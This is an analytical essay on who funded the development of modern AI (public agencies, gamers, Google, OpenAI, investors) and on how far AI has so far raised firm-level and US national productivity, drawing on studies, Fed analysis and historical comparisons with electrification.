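In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, convinced much of the field that neural networks worked. A neural network is software that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to bring its guesses closer to the right answers.

Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, traces the idea of neural networks to simple versions from the late 1950s, most notably Frank Rosenblatt's at Cornell University. The US Navy's research office paid for Rosenblatt's work. By the early 1970s most AI researchers had rejected neural networks, because nobody had a good way to train one with several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, again with some Navy money, showed that backpropagation could train such networks. This method works backwards from the error in the final answer, adjusting the weights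 in each layer.

Hinton moved to Toronto the following year. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that two bodies supported his research there while most of the field doubted it: the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a Canadian government agency, and CIFAR, a research institute funded by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme under Hinton to study how the brain learns and to build machines that could learn in similar ways. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in advertising its foresight, but the dates support the account, since few investors were looking at neural networks in 1987 or 2004.

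AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton University in 2007. The state was less helpful here, and Li has said that the project won none of the federal grants she applied for. She first planned to pay students $10 an hour to find pictures, but worked out that they would need 90 years. The team turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, and had 3.2 million labelled images by 2009. The paper that introduced the dataset, Deng (2009), acknowledges a US National Science Foundation grant to one co-author and research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo ran search engines and could expect to profit from software that recognised what was in a picture.

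Video game players paid for the graphics chips that were later used to train AI. A graphics chip draws a moving scene by doing many simple multiplications at once, and training a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker, released CUDA, a system for programming its chips to do other work, because it wanted customers beyond gaming. Government money also helped. Ian Buck, who led the development of CUDA, had built a forerunner at Stanford University partly with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactured Nvidia's chips, had started in 1987 with nearly half of its capital from Taiwan's government.

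Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's students, built a neural network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, for five to six days on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The three researchers predicted in the paper that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve the results further.

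Companies saw the value at once. Hinton and the two students formed a company, which Google bought in 2013, reportedly for $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind also bid. Until then, companies seeking profit had paid for the chips and some of the data, but hardly anyone had funded neural networks in order to sell them.

### The transformer and the companies that scaled it

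Google also paid for the next large advance. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight of its researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. A transformer processes all the words together and calculates how much each should affect the interpretation of the others. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", it can learn to connect "it" with "trophy". Many chips can share these calculations because they can run at the same time. The team trained the larger version of its model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips.

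Google wanted better translation and search, and its advertising profits meant it could afford long-term research. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so part of the profit that paid for the transformer came from a lack of competition. Google's researchers also built on "attention", a technique that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had published in 2014 with funding from Canadian public agencies and CIFAR.

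OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, did the most to show what larger transformers could do. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found a regular relationship between computing power and how badly a model predicts the next word:

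error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05.

By this formula, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Because this gain was predictable, companies could plan large investments around it, even though it may seem small.

OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion in donations, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million. In 2019 it set up a company that could sell investors a share of future profits, up to a cap, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Microsoft's cloud business competed with those of Amazon and Google, so it wanted a leading AI laboratory as a partner and customer. This is some of the clearest evidence for the first link, because the same people, with the same science and stated aim, tried to do without profit and concluded that they couldn't raise enough money. But they stood to gain from the change, and private donors are not the only alternative to investors.

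Competition mattered most in turning the research into products. Google had built chatbots but was slow to release them, perhaps because it earned most of its money from search and had little reason to replace it. OpenAI, which had no such business to protect, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released a rival within four months.

### Mazzucato and her critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that histories like AlexNet's are normal. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she traces the technologies in the iPhone to public funders. The American military paid for GPS and for the network that became the internet, and DARPA funded the research behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant. She says this is because private investors can handle risk when they can estimate the odds, but tend to avoid true uncertainty, where they can't. States can wait decades for a result, while venture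 capital often arrives only after the worst uncertainty has passed.

Mazzucato also objects to how the rewards are divided. In 2009 the US government backed loans to two young companies, $535 million for the solar manufacturer Solyndra and $465 million for the carmaker Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt and taxpayers bore the loss. Tesla repaid its loan, and its shareholders kept the gains.

Deirdre McCloskey, who credits modern growth to liberal ideas, and Alberto Mingardi, an Italian political theorist, reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that funding a component is different from inventing the product that uses it. The officials who funded GPS wanted to guide weapons and ships, and had no plans for using it in phones to find restaurants. Entrepreneurs had to risk their own money to discover what people would buy. McCloskey and Mingardi also accuse Mazzucato of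 choosing cases in which the state was involved and passing over the many inventions that owed it little. They add that public research has a hidden cost, because taxpayers might have spent the money on something else.

The history of AI doesn't fully support either side. The reply about unplanned uses works for GPS but not for neural networks, because one of the stated goals of CIFAR's 2004 programme was machines that learn. Mazzucato's picture of a state with a bold mission doesn't fit well either. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent the 1980s trying to build intelligent computers, mostly by programming them with logic, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over ten years, but both fell well short of their main goals. The public funding that mattered most for AlexNet was modest and long-term, and it let a few scientists pursue an idea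 that most of their colleagues had abandoned.

### Removing one contributor at a time

The rows below are judgements about what would probably have happened without each contributor, and the later ones are the least certain. A list of who paid can't settle the argument, because someone else might have paid instead.

| Contributor removed | Nearest substitute | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's Canadian funders | Public laboratories in other countries | A delay of perhaps a few years |
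| ImageNet | Photo collections inside large companies | A short delay, with less shared openly |
| Gaming chips | Supercomputers or specially designed chips | A longer delay and much higher costs |
| Google's transformer | Other designs based on attention | A short delay |
| Private investment since 2019 | A government programme on the scale of Apollo | Much slower progress, unless a government chose to race |

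There is good evidence for the first row. Hsu reports that in 2011 DanNet, a neural network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. It too ran on graphics chips, and Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that their own design resembled an earlier one from Schmidhuber's group. DanNet's contests used smaller datasets and did not change many minds, but someone would probably have tried a similar network on ImageNet before long.

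That makes Toronto replaceable, but not public research, because Schmidhuber's laboratory also depended largely on public money. Removing all public funding would have done far more damage than removing Toronto's alone. Neural networks might still have survived in a few corporate laboratories, such as AT&T's Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, built networks that banks used to read cheques. But very few companies have ever funded such long-term research.

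Studies of fields other than AI also suggest that public money adds to private research more than it replaces it. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence spending to separate cause from effect. They estimate that 10% more government-funded research in an industry leads firms to spend 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. Sabrina Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared energy start-ups that narrowly won a US government grant with others that narrowly missed one. Winning an early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital.

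The closest thing to a test of the last row is BLOOM, a language model that about a thousand volunteer researchers released in 2022. They trained it on a public supercomputer in France with computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier, but generally did worse in English, partly because its makers had trained it on 46 human languages. A state-backed project with the same published science had therefore fallen behind, as the market account predicts. But France spent a tiny fraction of what the companies did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of competition from that of money.

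No government has tried to build a leading model with a budget like Apollo's. Apollo shows that governments can spend that much when they fear a rival, and one might have done so for AI if companies had not moved first. But a government project probably would not also have produced cheap chatbots for hundreds of millions of people within a few years, since that took companies looking for customers.

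### China's mixture

China has relied on the state more openly than the United States has. In 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its public universities train most of the engineers, cities offer start-ups cheap computing, and state funds buy shares. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, raised more than a billion yuan from investors including the city of Hangzhou's funds.

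The result has been many strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But private companies built most of them. DeepSeek, whose models startled American investors in January 2025, belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, which paid for its research. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a publicly traded retailer and cloud company. These firms compete fiercely on price, and giving models away helps them win developers.

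China's chip industry, where the state has led the investment, has had a harder time. The third round of its national chip fund, in 2024, was 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Some earlier investments failed, including a chip factory in Wuhan with a planned cost of nearly $20 billion, which collapsed before it had made anything. Chinese firms have learned to make fairly advanced chips but still lag behind TSMC. China does better in AI models, where private firms compete, than in chips, where officials choose the projects, as the market account would predict. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because making chips is harder to learn from published papers, and other countries refuse to sell China the best machines for it.

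Chinese companies built on the transformer and other published research, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, so China's AI progress was not independent of the United States. China's experience is good evidence that a country can come close to the frontier under heavy state direction, provided that private firms still compete, but it doesn't show much about what either country would have achieved alone.

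### The American government's part

The US government has used many of the same tools. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories, on top of tax credits. The government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion of this for factories in Arizona. The main reason for the subsidies was security, because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised as grants. The deal addresses one of Mazzucato's complaints, since taxpayers will gain if Intel recovers.

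The US government has also hindered AI companies by restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia has lost customers, and Chinese laboratories have been slowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, never money. The restrictions also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, so the controls may have helped an industry that Washington wanted to hold back.

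The government matters less as a customer than it once did. In the early 1960s the American military and space programmes bought nearly all the first integrated circuits, at prices no ordinary business would have paid, which kept the industry going until costs fell. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Even the full $200 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Businesses and consumers have played the role for AI that the military played for chips, which counts in the market's favour.

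### Who owns the laboratories

Google and Meta, like ordinary companies, exist to make money for their shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people and a stated public purpose. Both also have unusual owners. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in charge when the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and kept a stake of about 26%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, puts the foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, roughly 0.02% of its holdings, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares that it can't easily sell. OpenAI may soon have public shareholders too, because it filed confidentially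 for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To protect that purpose, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. People who bought shares in November therefore have almost no say in the company's decisions.

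The founders' power may end before the trust's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Until then, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

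These arrangements complicate the claim that the pursuit of profit built AI. The founders of both laboratories said they had a different aim, and some may have been sincere. But their investors wanted a return, and competition limits what any owner can do, because customers can move to a better model even when a trust can choose the directors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help improve AI.

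### What this history says about the main engine

AI fits poorly with the claim that markets are enough by themselves. Public agencies and charities supported neural network research when companies mostly would not, and Taiwan's government helped found the firm that makes the chips. But AI does support the more modest claim that people would have gained less without markets. Gamers' spending made the computing cheap, and competing companies then turned a laboratory method into a product that ordinary people use.

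It is harder to say whether markets contributed most, because most of the result needed both markets and public research. Markets alone would probably have produced fast graphics chips and a few narrow uses of neural networks, such as reading cheques, while public research alone would have produced some clever models that few people outside universities used. Neither comes close to the AI of 2026. Weitze's accounting rule allows credit for the part that needed both to be split between them in any proportion.

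The answer also depends on the period. From the 1980s until 2012, public and charitable funders did more than investors to sustain research on the main ideas. Since 2019, companies have paid for nearly all of the growth in computing power and most of the best-known models. Someone who starts the story with ChatGPT will therefore give capitalism more credit than someone who starts with Rosenblatt, whose research the US Navy funded.

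## How far AI has raised productivity

The second link in the chain requires that people who use AI produce more per hour of work. Researchers have measured large gains in some jobs, but American output per hour is growing at about its average pace since 1947. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, credit AI with little of that growth so far.

### Support agents and programmers

The best-known gains come from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. From late 2020 the company gave some of them an AI assistant that followed each conversation and suggested replies. Because the rollout was staged, the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Those with the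 assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour.

Novices' productivity rose the most, by around 30%. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and their work got slightly worse. The assistant was trained on the best agents' chats, so it suggested their methods to beginners. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. This is strong evidence, because the agents were doing their ordinary jobs and the company could count the results. But support questions tend to repeat, and most jobs are harder to measure.

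METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In early 2025 it recruited 16 of them to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%. They often had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions.

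The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The AI tools it tested are also long out of date. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither result was precise enough to rule out zero effect. The real gains were probably bigger, because some programmers refused to take part to avoid working without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably helped most with those tasks. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

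Programmers now mostly use agents, AI programs that carry out a whole task instead of suggesting the next few lines of code. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, studied companies that were already using the coding tool Cursor when its maker turned on an agent by default. He found that they then accepted 39% more code changes a week than expected from the record of companies that had not been using Cursor.

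But more code does not always mean better software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote far more code for two months, then returned to their earlier pace. Their code remained more complicated and continued to trigger more automatic warnings about possible faults. Volunteers may have less time than companies to clean up code, and agents have improved since, but the two results together suggest that counting code changes overstates the productivity gain.

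### From one task to a whole firm

Executives describe much larger gains than researchers have measured. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports what several of them told a Federal Reserve conference in November. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. Erik Wexler, who runs the hospital group Providence, said software for transcribing appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

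These are the executives' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. But even a real fivefold gain at one task can make only a modest difference to a job. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest in meetings, planning and testing. If AI makes the coding five times faster, coding takes 6% of the week and the same total work takes 76%, so the programmer's output rises by about 32%. Even if AI did the coding instantly, output could rise by only 43%, because everything else would take as long as before.

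The doctors show another way statistics can miss gains. A doctor who used to finish notes at home and now spends evenings with family is better off. But if nobody recorded the hours of work at home and the doctor sees the same number of patients, measured output per hour stays the same.

Surveys of whole firms find far smaller effects than the conference speakers described. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. Around 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years. They used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

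That last figure helps to explain the others. If everyone in a firm used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and got 15% more done in those hours, the firm's output per hour would rise by

(1.5 / 40) × 15% ≈ 0.6%.

Few executives would notice a change that small among the other things that affect their sales. The same firm would gain 7.5% if its staff used AI for half the week, so how much of their time people spend using AI matters as much as how good it is.

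In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) used the accounts of over 12,000 European firms to estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%. Better-run firms may both adopt AI and grow faster for other reasons, so Aldasoro and colleagues predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. The gains were larger where firms also spent on training and software. The survey covered years before and after chatbots and counted older kinds of AI, so the 4% is not an estimate for today's agents. The result is consistent with the market account, under which productivity should rise most in the firms that adopt AI.

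### The national figures

American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which summarises the preliminary official release. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%. An annual rate assumes that the quarter's growth continues for a year, so productivity actually rose about 0.9% from the second quarter to the third.

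A single quarter is a poor guide to productivity growth. CFO Dive reported growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported 1.6% for the fourth. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier smooths out some of this variation. By that measure, growth was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It had been 2.8% in early 2026, when the comparison still included two unusually strong quarters from 2025.

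| Period | Growth in US output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Computer boom, about 1995 to 2004 | roughly 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The long-term average comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and the figure for the computer boom comes from the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), he calls the boom the only burst of fast growth since American productivity slowed sharply in the 1970s. Output per hour grows by 34% in a decade at 3% a year, and by 23% at 2.1% a year.

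Recent productivity growth is faster than in the 2010s but ordinary for the period since the Second World War. Growing at 2.2% a year since 2019, instead of 1.5%, has left American output per hour nearly 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the table doesn't show an AI boom yet. The United States was capitalist throughout the postwar period, while its productivity growth halved and then partly recovered, so private ownership and competition don't guarantee fast growth on their own.

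Weak hiring accounts for part of the latest rise in productivity. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics says the labour force is growing slowly, which holds down total hours worked. Spending has stayed strong, so businesses have produced more with almost the same hours. AI might be making this possible. Businesses might also be asking more of their existing staff, which can't go on for long.

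### Capital, labour quality and the remainder

Economists use growth accounting to find out where productivity growth comes from. It starts from the fact that an hour of work can yield more because workers have better equipment, because the workers themselves are more skilled, or because firms get more from the same equipment and skills:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of income × growth in labour quality) + growth in total factor productivity.

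Income shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, firms pay for an input roughly according to what it adds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates labour quality by sorting hours by workers' age, education and sex, and giving more weight to higher-paid groups. Total factor productivity is calculated as the growth that remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes better methods and new ideas, along with any measurement errors.

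Output in American private business outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital grew by 2.7%, and labour input, which combines hours with quality, grew by 1.1%. Together they grew by 1.7%, which implies weights of about 0.375 for capital and 0.625 for labour. With those weights, capital contributed 1.0 percentage points to output growth and labour contributed 0.7. Total factor productivity contributed another 0.8. The contributions add up to 2.5 instead of 2.6 because the published figures are rounded.

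Output grew by 2.6% and labour input, meaning hours adjusted for quality, by 1.1%, so output per adjusted hour grew by 1.5%. Capital grew 1.6 points faster than labour, so better-equipped workers account for 0.375 × 1.6 = 0.6 points of that growth. The other 0.8 or 0.9 points came from total factor productivity.

Total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. It should have sped up if AI were already making businesses much more efficient. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, concludes that capital spending, including spending on AI, raised productivity more in 2025 than efficiency gains did. This spending does contribute, since a worker with better software can produce more, but businesses could have bought other equipment with the money.

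Even total factor productivity can be misleading when the economy is running unusually hard or slowly. A bakery that fills its ovens all day gets more bread from each oven than one that leaves them half empty, even if both use the same methods. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, adjusts for this. The table shows averages of his estimates from *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026).

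| Average growth a year | Whole historical period | Last 10 years | Since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.31% | 2.15% | 2.85% |
| Total factor productivity | 1.21% | 1.09% | 1.58% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms run | 1.24% | 1.11% | 1.16% |

Businesses seem to have been using their workers and machines more intensively, while underlying efficiency has grown at its usual pace. Growth in the first two rows picked up soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which looks like the start of an AI boom. The third row adjusts for the more intensive use, and there the pickup almost vanishes. The adjustment relies on indirect signs of effort, so it could be off by a few tenths of a point, but the error would have to be much larger for the data to have missed anything like the computer boom.

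### An imported server

Spending on AI also adds less to GDP than the size of the investments suggests. Statisticians calculate GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports.

Suppose an American company buys a data-centre server from Taiwan for $1 million. Investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so American GDP does not change. This is correct, because the server was made in Taiwan. If the company also pays American electricians $200,000 to install it, GDP rises by $200,000.

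*Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Joseph Politano's figures for net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers. These imports rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual pace of $450 billion, or about 1.4% of GDP, in the summer of 2026. Because these computers are imported, investment figures alone make AI's boost to the economy look much larger than it is.

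Buying the server can even make productivity look worse for a while. The server counts as capital as soon as it is installed, but it adds nothing to output until customers use it, so measured total factor productivity falls. The lasting benefit comes from what people do with the server. It may later earn its owner $400,000 a year after the cost of power, and this does count towards American GDP, whether the customers are in Ohio or Germany.

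### How much of the growth is due to AI

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks that the recent productivity gains largely predate AI. Roytburg reports that they came mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and companies' restraint after overhiring in the pandemic. The period of faster growth began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, which fits his view. An average over seven years could hide a later burst from AI, but Fernald's adjusted figures since 2023 show no sign of one.

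In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a review published in November, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of chatbots. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of their analysis was done in June 2026, so it misses the newest agents. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, because it is spreading widely, improving quickly and leading to further inventions, as electricity did.

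Some optimists also accept the finding. James Pethokoukis, who expects AI to raise growth, writes in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (Pethokoukis, 2026) that it is no surprise, and that businesses will be eager to talk about their gains once they have them. So the disagreement is mostly about future productivity gains.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, says companies are buying chips, buildings and electricity for AI now, while any improvement in what the economy can produce will come later. He gives no date for it in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026). Meanwhile, the extra demand is pushing prices up. Demand from data centres has made chips and copper more expensive, and smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic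 impact*). Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, expects productivity gains to slow inflation modestly within the next few years (Irwin 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

Jefferson's point matters to the argument for capitalism because someone who buys a phone in 2026 pays for AI through the price of the phone's chips, whether or not AI has made that person more productive.

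Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, is more hopeful because he thinks AI might help people come up with ideas faster. Most inventions raise the level of productivity once. If an assistant makes every office worker 5% faster, output per hour rises by 5% and then goes back to growing at its old rate. But a tool that helps people invent could raise the growth rate itself. In Aghion and Howitt's model, if AI cut the wait between 10% improvements from five years to a little over three, an industry's growth would rise from about 1.9% to 2.9% a year for as long as invention stayed that fast.

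Warsh can point to real discoveries. Carollo and colleagues mention OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They also note that AI is used to write code for AI research, which could make the tools improve faster. But a proof doesn't raise output per hour until someone builds something with it, and a new drug must go through years of trials. Warsh says only that AI "could supercharge idea generation", and he warns that share prices and the economy could fall if the returns disappoint.

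Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads Warsh's task force on jobs and productivity, doubts that good ideas will be enough. In Brown's account, he divides the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow-changing ones, such as health care, education and housing. He blames regulation and a lack of competition for the slow pace of change. If the fast-changing industries made up 20% of the economy and raised their productivity by 5% a year, while the rest stood still, the economy would grow by only 1% a year.

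Andreessen's arithmetic is sound, but his diagnosis is only partly right. Licensing rules keep software from doing some of a doctor's work. But much of what people pay for is a nurse's time with a patient or a teacher's time with a child, and removing a regulation would not let one nurse bathe twice as many patients in an hour. Andreessen invests in technology companies that would gain from looser rules, though he was hardly promoting AI when he told the conference that growth "may not grow very much".

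### Electric factories

Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity, and economists who expect more from AI often mention electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once been in the same position. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

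In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Factories had several floors because machines had to stay close to the shaft. The first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine with one big motor, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping them all. These changes required new buildings and new habits. American manufacturing productivity finally surged in the 1920s, and David credited electrification with about half of the speed-up.

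Factories were slow to switch from steam to electricity partly because their owners wanted profit, and competition did not prevent the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam factory costs $50,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs $30,000 plus $25,000 a year for a new building. An owner who already has a steam factory saves $5,000 a year by keeping it. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so steam would cost $75,000 a year and electricity $55,000, and the newcomer chooses electricity. The older firm switches when its building wears out, or when newcomers have pushed prices too low for it to continue with steam.

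If AI spreads in the same way, new companies should gain first. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told the Fed conference that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. According to Brown, start-ups are also more willing than older companies to let AI develop products by itself. The increase in new businesses is an early sign at best, because many are tiny and most will never employ anyone.

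AI could take less time than electricity did to raise productivity, because an office doesn't need a new building to use a chatbot, and a software update can reach every customer in a day. But people and organisations still have to change their habits. A bank that uses AI to draft loan decisions in seconds gains little if a committee still meets once a week to approve them.

### The J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, adds a measurement problem to David's story. To use a new technology well, firms train people, clean up their data and redesign jobs. This work is an investment, like building a factory, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, so its graph looks like a J.

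Suppose a firm where 100 people make 100 units a day moves five of them to setting up AI. The other 95 make 95 units, and since the firm still pays 100 people, its measured productivity falls by 5%. The five are building something useful, but it isn't included in the figures. Two years later the system is ready, all 100 people are back at their usual work, and they make 112 units a day. The firm now looks 18% more productive than it did during the setup, but the real improvement since the start is 12%.

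Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, economists in the Federal Reserve system and at Southern Methodist University, built this into a model of the American economy. In the model, a technology that could raise total factor productivity by 1% leads firms to increase their spending on training and reorganisation by about 7% straight away, and measured total factor productivity drops by about 0.4%. Such spending was about 5% of GDP in the 2010s, so a 7% increase equals about 0.35% of GDP, close to the size of the productivity drop. Hours worked and inflation rise before the benefits arrive, much as Jefferson describes.

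Kristina McElheran and colleagues found this pattern in American factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using government survey data from before ChatGPT. After adopting AI, factories at first became less productive than similar ones without it. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. The study covers older and more specialised AI, such as systems that check parts for defects, but it shows that the dip can happen.

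This reasoning is risky because a J-curve can be used to explain away any bad result. Even stalled or falling productivity can be taken as a sign that AI is about to raise it. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also consider a boom in which firms invest for gains that never come. Its early stages look the same as those of a boom in which the gains arrive, with heavy investment, rising prices and no improvement in productivity, but it ends with firms cutting their investment and the economy slumping.

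### Telling a delay from a small effect

The national figures so far can't show whether AI will bring large productivity gains later, such as in 2030, or only ever small ones, because both forecasts imply much the same figures for 2026. The figures do count against the idea that an AI productivity boom has already begun.

The most useful data would follow the same firms for several years. If gains take time, firms that began using AI seriously in 2023 should by now be pulling ahead of those that began in 2025, and both should be ahead of similar firms that have hardly started. If AI's effect is small, the early starters should have no growing advantage. Researchers would need to know how much each firm uses AI, since a company with a few chatbot subscriptions and one that runs its accounts with agents both answer yes when a survey asks whether they use it. They would also need each firm's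 record from before it adopted AI, because well-run firms were growing faster anyway.

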